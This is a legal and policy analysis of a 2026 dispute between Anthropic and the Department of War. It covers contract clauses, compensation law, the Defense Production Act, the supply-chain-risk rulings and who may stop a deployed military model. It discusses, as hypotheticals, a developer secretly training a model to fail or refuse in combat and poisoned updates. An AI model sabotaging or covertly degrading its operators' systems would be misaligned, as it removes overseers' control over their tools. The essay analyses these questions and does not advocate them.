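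The disputes clause has two versions. The basic version covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which leaves some room to argue that a serious enough breach by the government frees the contractor to stop performing. Alternate I also covers disputes "relating to" the contract, which removes most of the room for that argument. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 233.215* (2024), the Department uses Alternate I for missiles, aircraft and related electronic systems, and whenever a contracting officer decides that continued performance is vital to national security. A contracting officer could easily decide that about a model that staff use to analyze intelligence.

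If a copy of Claude is already running, Anthropic has to do little to meet its duty to keep performing during a dispute, because the copy works without Anthropic's help. The duty matters much more if the contract promises new versions, because Anthropic then can't lawfully withhold the next one while the dispute continues.

#### Suspending the license or ending the contract

The FAR clause ranks the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The disputes paragraph is in the second rank and software license agreements are in the fourth. The clause doesn't mention suspending a software license, but if Anthropic's license allowed it to suspend the Department's rights after a breach, the duty to continue would probably override that term.

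The GSAM version is clearer. The supplier may not unilaterally cancel or suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. If the supplier believes the agency has broken the agreement, it must pursue a claim and keep performing. The exception could help a developer, but the clause also overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreement, so a right to suspend is safest in the main contract.

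The same clause weakens several other terms that developers rely on. A supplier can't reduce the government's rights by updating its terms after the award, so a significant change that Google or Anthropic made to a policy on its website would not bind the agency. The supplier can audit the agency's compliance if the license allows it, but must pay for the audit. A court can issue an injunction against the government over the license only where a statute explicitly provides for one.

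Under the FAR clause, only the government has the right to terminate. The government can end the contract whenever it likes and pay for the work done, or end it for cause if the contractor defaults. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement, which would require special wording or a different kind of contract.

A shutdown lock would not get around these rules. If a developer let a permit expire during a dispute to force the Department to comply, the developer would probably be in breach of contract itself. The Department could then terminate the contract for cause and claim damages.

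Most developers that want to leave have to wait until the contract ends, and the government often holds options to extend it without the company's consent. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. The contract isn't public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Stopping early would also have damaged its official performance record, which agencies consult when they award new contracts. Google finished the work and did not seek a follow-on contract. It later won other defense and intelligence business, so a developer can decline one project without losing the government as a customer.

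#### Which contracts do these clauses cover?

| Arrangement | Must the developer continue during a dispute? | Can it suspend the license? | Against whom can it claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard commercial contract with the Department | Yes | Probably not, unless the main contract allows it | The government |
| Order under a General Services Administration contract | Yes | Only if the contract allows it | The government |
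| Prototype agreement | Only if the agreement requires it | If the agreement allows it | The government, as the agreement provides |
| Subcontract with an integrator | If the subcontract requires it, as many do | If the subcontract allows it | The integrator |

A prototype agreement gives a developer the best chance of reserving meaningful rights. The FAR and the statute on contract disputes generally don't apply to these agreements, so the parties can write their own rules. They could give the developer a right to stop work after a breach, or send disputes to a senior official for a quick decision. The 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were prototype agreements. But the Department can ask for the standard duties in a prototype agreement too, and a right to stop work doesn't prevent the Department from ending the agreement first. It canceled Anthropic's two-year agreement after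 designating the company a supply chain risk.

The standard clauses are also changing. A council of federal agencies is rewriting the FAR, and it replaced each part with interim text before starting formal rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The council proposed new rules on disputes in June 2026. Its September proposals covered commercial purchases, and a final set was still to come, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The wording in a contract signed this year may therefore differ from the codified clauses. The agencies seem unlikely to drop the requirement that contractors keep working during a dispute, since a federal statute expressly lets them impose it.

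### Money instead of the model

A private customer that kept running Claude after its license ended would risk a court order to stop and delete its copies. If the Department did the same, its position would be different because of 28 U.S.C. § 1498.

When the government uses a patented invention without permission or infringes a copyright, § 1498 lets the owner sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", but not for an injunction. The statute also covers a contractor that infringes for the government with its authorization or consent. If the Department told Amazon Web Services or Palantir to keep running Claude, Anthropic would generally have to claim money from the government and could not use copyright law to stop that company.

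§ 1498 works like a compulsory license whose price a court sets later. If a year's use of a model normally cost $20 million and the Department kept using it for six extra months, a court might award the developer about $10 million. That would be a modest cost for a department that needed the time to replace the model.

The award can also be far smaller than the owner expects. The Navy bought 38 licenses for a 3D-graphics program from Bitmanagement and copied the program onto hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement first asked for nearly $600 million. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, based mainly on how many people had actually used the program, and an appeals court upheld the award in January 2025. A developer in the same position would have to prove how much the military had used its model, and on a classified network only the military has the usage records.

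Copyright may not protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and a training program calculates the weights automatically. No court has settled the question. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer would have to rely on its contract or on trade secret law. A claim that the government had taken a trade secret would normally also be for money, as compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

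A contract could improve the developer's position by requiring the Department to delete its copies of the model on a fixed date. Most officials would comply, because agencies generally try to follow their contracts. But if the Department refused, the developer could still only claim money. Deleting the model also wouldn't remove what Claude had already produced. TechNet points out that contractors use Claude to write code and often can't tell afterwards which lines it wrote.

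Anthropic won court orders against the government in 2026, but they concerned retaliation and the supply chain designation. The company did not ask a court to enforce its usage policy or to make the Department return Claude.

### Secret evidence

To prove a breach, a developer needs evidence of what the military did with the model. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep that evidence out of the lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. If a judge finds the claim of privilege valid, the developer can't overcome it by showing how badly it needs the evidence. The privilege can exclude the evidence even from lawyers with security clearances.

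The Supreme Court considered what this means for contractors in a case about the A-12, a stealth aircraft whose contract the Navy terminated for default in 1991. The builders, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, argued that they had fallen behind because the government hadn't shared what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that argument without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day the companies sued. The government could not recover about $1.35 billion it had paid them, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they wanted. The parties settled in 2014.

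If a court left the parties where they are in a dispute over a classified model, the Department would benefit because it has the weights and is already using them. The developer would get neither a ruling nor compensation.

A contract can reduce the problem by making the developer's rights depend on facts that aren't secret. For example, the Department could promise to send a signed compliance statement every three months. If a statement didn't arrive, Anthropic could prove that without knowing anything about military operations. The missing statement would not prove a prohibited use, but it would be a breach that a court could deal with in public.

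### Could the government compel supply?

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The government never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this.

The Act clearly lets the President put defense orders first. A company that receives such an order generally has to accept it and fill it before its other work, if it can. Willfully refusing is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. If Anthropic had been short of computing power, the government could very probably have required it to serve the Department before its commercial customers.

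Hegseth wanted the same product on different terms, which is more unusual. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier reject one if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic says it has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy, and both disputed restrictions were always in the version for military work. Anthropic therefore has a good argument that the restrictions were regular terms.

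In response, the government could have argued that Anthropic's terms were open to negotiation, since the company had already relaxed its policy for military customers and offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The Commerce Department could also change its own rule. The Act gives the President broad power to allocate materials, services and facilities, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess him on national defense. Still, that power was designed to deal with shortages. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and lacked only Anthropic's permission to use them in two ways.

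The Act would have been an even weaker basis for forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude. Removing a contract term doesn't remove refusals the developer has trained into the weights, so the Department might also have wanted a new model. But under the same Commerce Department rules, a supplier can reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic didn't sell a Claude trained to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. An order to create one would also have raised a serious First Amendment question, because some courts have treated computer code as speech.

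The Act also does not let the government seize the weights. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Forced retraining also had a practical problem. If officials believed their later argument about poisoned updates, they should have been especially wary of a model that Anthropic had trained under threat of prosecution.

The Act might have been more useful to the Department against Palantir, the integrator. It protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order. If the Department had ordered Palantir to provide Claude without the restrictions, Palantir could have argued that Anthropic had no right to sue it for ignoring the usage policy. The Department would not have needed to retrain anything, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by technical means.

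### The contract clause proposed in 2026

The government can avoid most of these disputes by writing the rights it wants into every contract. On March 6, 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a clause for companies that sell AI through its purchasing schedules, which are standing contracts that many agencies can order from. According to LexBlog, the clause would override any other contract terms on AI, including commercial license terms. It would largely reverse the policy of accepting a company's usual license for orders under these contracts.

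The proposal would also limit what a developer could see. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes an "eyes off" standard that restricts human review of government data. Anthropic already could not see military prompts on classified networks, but on an ordinary cloud service the standard could stop a developer's staff from reading prompts to check for misuse.

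The government would gain the power to test a company's models at any time for bias, truthfulness and safety, without explaining its methods. If a model failed to meet the government's "Unbiased AI Principles", the agency could suspend its use or terminate the contract for cause. The developer would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and give daily updates.

The clause was still a proposal in April. It would not automatically apply to the Department's own contracts or to prototype agreements. But the Department can also order through the schedules, and its rules on commercial software licenses don't cover software it buys that way. In July the General Services Administration also told its staff to start using new text in place of its codified purchasing rules, part by part (GSA, 2026). A developer selling through a schedule therefore needs to check which version of each clause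 its contract contains before relying on a usage policy.

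## How have the courts treated a developer's control over its model?

Two federal courts disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in rulings issued within a month of each other. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude did not make the company a supply chain risk. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held by two votes to one that the Department of War could treat it as one. The judges applied different statutes and disagreed about whether Congress meant to stop a developer from openly limiting what its model does, and neither ruling depended on a kill switch.

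### Two statutes, two courts

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used both statutes on March 3. The statutes look similar, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense act of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
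| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Where it applies | National security systems | Information technology across the executive branch |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware onto the Department's classified networks, according to Lawfare. In 2012 the Department's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 Act followed alarm about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecommunications equipment.

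Much of the D.C. Circuit case depended on whether Congress meant "manipulate" in a hostile or a neutral sense. The word can describe what a con man does to his victim or what a doctor does to a dislocated shoulder. "Subvert", by contrast, nearly always describes something hostile.

A company can challenge a § 3252 designation as it would most agency decisions, by suing in a district court. Under the 2018 Act, a company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. No other court can hear such a petition, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic therefore filed in both the district court in San Francisco and the D.C.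 Circuit on March 9, and neither court had to follow the other's rulings.

### The California ruling: contract terms are not sabotage

Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, argued in his risk memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms alone met the statutory definition. He wrote that the terms were "unreasonably restrictive" and that Anthropic was seeking an operational veto through them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this. It read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A 2010 Senate report supported that reading, describing the problem as counterfeit parts and malicious code. Anthropic had stated its two restrictions in its contracts and argued for them by email and in the press. It had also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

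The government also argued that the open dispute might lead Anthropic to sabotage an update. The court answered that many defense suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed in having asked questions and defended its terms in public. The court saw an "inferential leap" from that conduct to sabotage, and said that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms. If distrust alone were enough, the Secretary could exclude almost anyone, and the limits Congress wrote into the statute would mean nothing.

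The government asked for the greatest possible deference, arguing that predicting sabotage risks is the Department's expertise. The court said that even with such deference it needed some "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage, and it found none. This is a demanding standard for a law about risk, because a competent saboteur leaves little evidence beforehand. But the government had extensive records of its dealings with Anthropic and pointed to nothing in them that looked like preparation for sabotage.

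#### Less intrusive measures

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which measures he considered and why they would not work. Secretary Hegseth stated the conclusion but gave no reasons. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees and discussed no alternative in any of them.

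The obvious alternative was for the Department to stop buying from Anthropic, which it could do under ordinary purchasing rules and with Anthropic's cooperation. The Department replied that those rules would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. The court noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules appear to have ways of handling it. The Department could also have kept the version of Claude it had already tested and accepted no new one while it looked for a replacement. This would have removed the danger of a poisoned update without interrupting any work.

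The court found other procedural faults. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but it was written by Michael, who holds a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. His memorandum is dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.

#### The constitutional holdings

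The court also found two constitutional violations. The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract terms, and it failed to do so. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk.

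The second was a violation of due process under the Fifth Amendment, because the government gave Anthropic no notice of its concerns and no chance to answer them first. The court thought notice would have made a difference, since the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works once it is on a military system, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

The court set aside the designation, but Anthropic lost its claim that President Trump had exceeded his powers and its claims against some of the agencies. The court also left the Department free to buy AI from another supplier.

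### The D.C. Circuit asks about updates

Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao heard the other case. Anthropic first asked them to suspend the second designation while the case went on. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

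The two courts viewed the harm from the government's measures differently. In California, Anthropic said the measures could cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The California court also took seriously the evidence that the measures would discourage others from speaking. The D.C. Circuit judges thought Anthropic had not shown that its own speech had suffered during the case, and they treated its losses as mainly financial.

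In its April order, the D.C. Circuit also told both sides to answer three questions in their briefs. Two were about whether the court had the power to hear the case. The third was whether, and how, Anthropic can affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". The law firm Jones Walker noted that this question concerned the same issue as Lin's preliminary finding, two weeks earlier, that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. But the question also covered what Anthropic does before delivery. The judges had already observed that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses Anthropic considers harmful.

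Here too, Anthropic tried to use the government's new focus on updates against it. In a filing that Law & Crime quoted, the company said that Hegseth had abandoned the "demonstrably false premise" of a veto over deployed models, and that this retreat was enough to make the designation unlawful. The argument relies on the general rule that a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, but Michael's original memorandum had also briefly mentioned updates, which made the argument harder for Anthropic to make.

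At the hearing on May 19, Judges Katsas and Rao pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026). Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the Pentagon would lose. The judges also discussed how hard it is to give a fixed ruling on a technology whose abilities and risks keep changing (Lawfare, *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit*).

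On June 3 the Department reconsidered and reaffirmed the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two cases.

### The majority: what Anthropic does, not why

On September 25 the court denied both petitions. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They held that the Department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the 2018 Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

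Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the Act against hostile states and other bad actors, so a supply chain risk had to involve ill intent. The majority disagreed, considering "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to CCIA, the judges concluded from a close reading of the definition that its verbs require neither a bad motive nor secrecy. They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

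Under these definitions, training a new version of a model can easily count as manipulation. Suppose Anthropic trains the next Claude to refuse to choose targets for a weapon that fires without human approval. It announces the change, explains that the model makes too many mistakes for such work, and gives the Department a month to test the new version. Even with this openness and good reasons, the training would count as manipulation, because Anthropic has controlled the model's design to prevent a use the Department wants.

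The Department could keep the old version instead, but only by falling behind as newer models came out.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, and "extract data" doesn't specify a motive. Congress also had the 2011 definition as a model, but in 2018 it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". There is also the practical argument that if Claude refuses an urgent request during a battle, Anthropic's good intentions don't help the soldiers who needed the answer.

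The majority also said that courts owe the Department "more deference" when a decision involves "assessments of national security", so the Department needs only adequate support for its judgment that there is a real risk of Anthropic restricting the next model, not proof that it will. The majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims too. Weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and the judges found that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

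### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, but also considered the Act's history and reached the opposite result. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Department exactly what it would not allow, so nothing it had done was deceptive.

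The usual argument for a reading like hers is that when a law lists specific things and ends with a general phrase, courts normally take the phrase to cover more things of the same kind. A park sign that bans "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably covers a quad bike but not a stroller. In the 2018 Act, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, all things that spies do.

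The majority's meaning also makes part of the definition pointless. If "manipulate" only means "control", Congress had no need to mention sabotage, because a saboteur controls a product too. The word appears in both halves of the definition, so under the neutral meaning the Act covers the risk that someone may control a product so as to control its use, a risk that every company selling software presents.

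Henderson focused on what this would mean for suppliers. She called the majority's definition "sterilized" and wrote that under it, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits on how its product works and the Department considers those limits unreasonable. A law about hidden dangers would then apply most clearly to companies that openly state their limits.

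This is a strong objection, and I think her reading fits the wording better. But it has a drawback. Suppose a supplier openly announces that its next update will stop working in any war the supplier considers unjust. The danger to an operation would be obvious, but the Department could not use § 4713 because the supplier has not deceived anyone. It would have to rely on its ordinary power to stop buying. That would usually be enough for a product it buys directly, but it would take longer for one that a subcontractor has built into something else.

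### Why the missing kill switch did not settle the matter

The table applies the three readings to hypothetical cases. The judges did not rule on these cases, so the answers are inferences from their reasoning.

| What the developer does | § 3252, California court | § 4713, majority | § 4713, Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly trains a model to fail during an attack | Covered | Covered | Covered |
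| Secretly trains in a refusal it believes is ethical | Arguable | Covered | Probably covered |
| Announces a refusal and trains it in | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Forbids a use by contract but leaves the model unchanged | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Delivers a model that refuses by accident | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The clearest disagreement is over the announced refusal, which does not involve a kill switch. Even if Anthropic proved that it has no connection to any military network, the third row of the table would be the same.

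The fourth row is closest to what Anthropic had done by March. The majority's reading covers Anthropic mainly because a company that cares this much about a restriction could build it into its next model. The last row is also less certain than it looks. The majority's definition of "manipulate" includes the word "skillfully", which hardly describes a mistake, but a company might deliberately train a model to refuse one thing and find that it also refuses something else.

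Both courts considered Anthropic's power over future versions of its model, and both made correct observations about it. Lin reasoned that every AI company has this power, so it could not justify singling out one of them. The majority in the other court reasoned that it was a real means of limiting what the military could do, even though OpenAI and Google had it too.

The California court thought Anthropic's openness made sabotage less likely, but the majority saw it as good evidence that Anthropic was prepared to restrict the Department's use of Claude.

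How a court reads § 4713 probably affects the First Amendment question too. If the statute lets the Department exclude a supplier because of its restrictions, the government can more easily argue that it would have acted regardless of what Anthropic told the newspapers. That argument was much weaker in California, because the court there had held that the restrictions were not a lawful ground for the designation.

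The California court pointed out that the government would still have feared a secret change to Claude even if Anthropic had signed an "all lawful uses" clause. Yet the Department had threatened the designation to make Anthropic sign one. The majority's reading explains that threat better, because a supplier that gives up its restrictions has less reason to build them into a model.

### Does the ruling reach every developer?

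The majority's definition of "manipulate" can cover every developer that trains and updates a model for the government. Each developer controls how its next version behaves, and every major commercial model refuses some requests. OpenAI may fit the definition better than Anthropic did if it really runs its own safeguards on classified networks, because it could then deny a use without training a new model.

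Even if the definition is met, an agency can exclude a supplier under § 4713 only if it also finds that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It normally has to notify the company and consider its response first, but for urgent national security reasons it can act immediately, as the Department did here.

These requirements would protect a developer better if courts examined them closely. After this ruling, the Department decides which restrictions are unreasonable, and the judges defer to much of its reasoning. The developers at risk are probably those whose limits the Department dislikes, rather than those with the most technical control. xAI trains new versions of Grok just as Anthropic trains new versions of Claude, but xAI agreed to lawful use, and nobody has suggested excluding it.

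The ruling could also affect companies that don't work with language models. A drone maker might program its aircraft not to fly near civilian airports and say so in the manual. If the Department wanted to fly there and the company refused to remove the limit, the company would be controlling the product to deny a use. CCIA warns contractors about this kind of uncertainty. Its members sell technology to the government and would like a narrow definition, but the warning follows from the majority's wording.

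Two features of the 2018 Act make the ruling more important than an ordinary three-judge decision. The D.C. Circuit hears every challenge under § 4713, so no other appeals court can adopt Henderson's reading instead. The Act also covers civilian agencies, whose heads could use the same definition against a company whose model refuses to help with, for example, immigration enforcement.

The ruling does not let the Department control a contractor's work for other customers. In April, the D.C. Circuit noted that under the designation, contractors could still use Claude in work for anyone other than the Department.

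### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which requires a majority vote of the court's active judges. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, and full rehearings are rare. Still, a divided panel, a new question of law and a definition this broad are good reasons to grant one.

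If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it decides. The designation would remain in effect, because the Department, not the panel, made it, and the court refused in April to put it on hold. If the full court declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary order on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and it was still paused when Lin issued her final decision in August. To challenge the August decision, the government would have to file a separate appeal within 60 days of a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", because that word is not in the definition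 in § 3252.

For now, only the second designation applies to Anthropic, but it still lets the Department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the classified networks, because no court has ordered the Department to buy from the company again. It would let Anthropic compete for that work, and other developers could put a restriction in a contract without giving the Department a legal ground for calling them a supply chain risk.

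## Who should be able to stop a military model?

Who should be able to stop a model that the military is already using depends on what has gone wrong. The courts did not decide this question, only whether the Department of War could exclude Anthropic.

If Claude started labeling ambulances as troop carriers, nobody would want that to continue, so someone with technical knowledge would need to notice the fault and take the model out of use quickly. But if Claude worked perfectly in a program that tracks millions of Americans, the people in charge would want the program to continue, so stopping it would require the authority to overrule them.

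Roughly the same distinction applies to Anthropic's two restrictions. The restriction on autonomous weapons was mainly about the mistakes models would make, while the one on surveillance was about a task they would do well.

### When the model malfunctions

Military staff can stop a faulty model faster than anyone else, because they or their contractors control the machines. They also know which tasks depend on the model, so an officer might take it off target analysis at once but leave it sorting supply requests. A developer that can't see how staff use the model cannot make that choice.

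However, the developer is more likely to recognize the fault. If a model made a particular dangerous error once in every 100,000 prompts, the developer's commercial service, handling 50 million prompts a day, would produce it about 500 times daily, and some customers would complain. A military network handling 20,000 prompts a day would produce it about once every five days, and staff might dismiss each case as a fluke. The developer's advantage is smaller for faults that appear only in the military version or only in military work.

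Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Department on making models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the Department had not accepted. His argument is a good reason for a developer to refuse a sale or warn its customer, but a weaker reason to let the developer stop a model in use, because a sudden shutdown can also get people killed.

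A developer also has a reason to keep quiet about faults, because it could lose the next contract if it admits one. If its knowledge matters this much, the military should require it to report serious faults rather than let it decide whether to report them.

### The case for military control

One argument is that commanders answer for what their forces do, so they should control the tools. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties when their staff use AI. If a company switched off a model that warned a base of incoming missiles, the commander would have to answer for deaths he had no way to prevent.

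This is a good argument against giving a company a kill switch. It doesn't show that a commander must be free to use a product in every lawful way, since commanders already work with equipment that has limits. They also need to know about a model's faults before anyone can fairly hold them responsible for using it.

#### Reliability in combat

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company is able to block the use of an AI system that military missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This means a developer could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy.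 Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The rule is very hard to satisfy if read literally. Amazon Web Services is able to stop any model it runs for the military, even if a contract forbids it. OpenAI's safety stack would have the same problem if it can block requests. Only a system that government staff run would clearly comply, so agencies will probably settle for contractual promises in many cases. The rule would have changed little for Claude, which Anthropic could not disable anyway.

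The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues more broadly that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case.

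The three actions carry different risks. An unexpected change during a battle is far more dangerous than a written condition that officers have known about for months and can plan around. The Department can also reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier's model ready, and the memorandum directs agencies to buy from several suppliers.

#### Elected government over private companies

The strongest argument for military control is democratic, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a chain of command from the American people through their elected President to the soldier. Thayer argues that officials accountable to the public, rather than "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war.

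Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Thayer's objection would be very strong against a developer that waited until the military depended on its model to add a restriction. But Anthropic's terms included its two restrictions from the start, and the Department later asked to change them.

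The democratic argument also doesn't settle who in the government should decide. Congress is elected too, and it has never voted to let the military use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. If the Department's lawyers conclude that no statute forbids such a program, the executive branch is deciding a question Congress left open.

### The case for a developer's role

Anthropic's supporters argue that the law has too many gaps. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT support Amodei's point about data that agencies buy without a warrant, and add that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of the Constitution's protection for data that people have shared with a company. On this view, a developer's restriction is valuable because it can cover uses that the law doesn't restrict.

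A contract restriction covers only one company's models. When Anthropic refused to drop its terms, the Department moved to other suppliers, and it could have done the same if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off. A statute would bind every supplier and every agency it named. A developer's refusal can still draw attention to a gap in the law, and several senators introduced bills on military AI in the months after Anthropic's refusal.

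ACLU and CDT also argue that enforcement of existing privacy law is weak and open to abuse. Their brief cites two lawsuits that show how hard it is to challenge secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue over a surveillance law because they could not show that it would be used against them. In 2021, a federal appeals court ended Wikimedia's case against the National Security Agency because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

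The lack of outside scrutiny is a better argument for inspectors with access to the records than for relying on the developer. A developer has some connection to the program, but Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude either.

Giving the developer a say would also mean letting it decide what its restrictions cover. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, said that any mass data collection an AI examines is mass surveillance "by simple definition". Under his definition, Anthropic's restriction would rule out a lot of ordinary intelligence work.

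When an official complained that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was unworkable, Asaro saw two possible explanations. Surveillance may be impossible to define in the age of AI, or officials may want to do what the restrictions forbid and prefer to call it a gray area. An outsider can't tell which is right without seeing the programs. Either way, it would be better for someone other than the company or the officials running the programs to decide the hard cases.

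### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense already has rules about stopping weapons that act on their own, in Directive 3000.09. It issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

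Both kinds of weapon must have "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive also applies the Department's 2020 AI principles, under which staff must be able to deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior".

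None of this guarantees that an operator can stop every attack after it begins. The directive requires that operators of one category, operator-supervised weapons, be able to step in and end an attack, but it also permits autonomous weapons outside that category. If a missile has no radio link, for example, someone could deactivate it before launch but not afterwards.

The table applies the directive to hypothetical systems. Senior approval means three top officials must approve a weapon before development and again before use.

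| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under the crew's supervision | Yes | No |
| Program that attacks enemy computers by itself | No | No |
| Model that suggests targets to an officer | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | Probably not |
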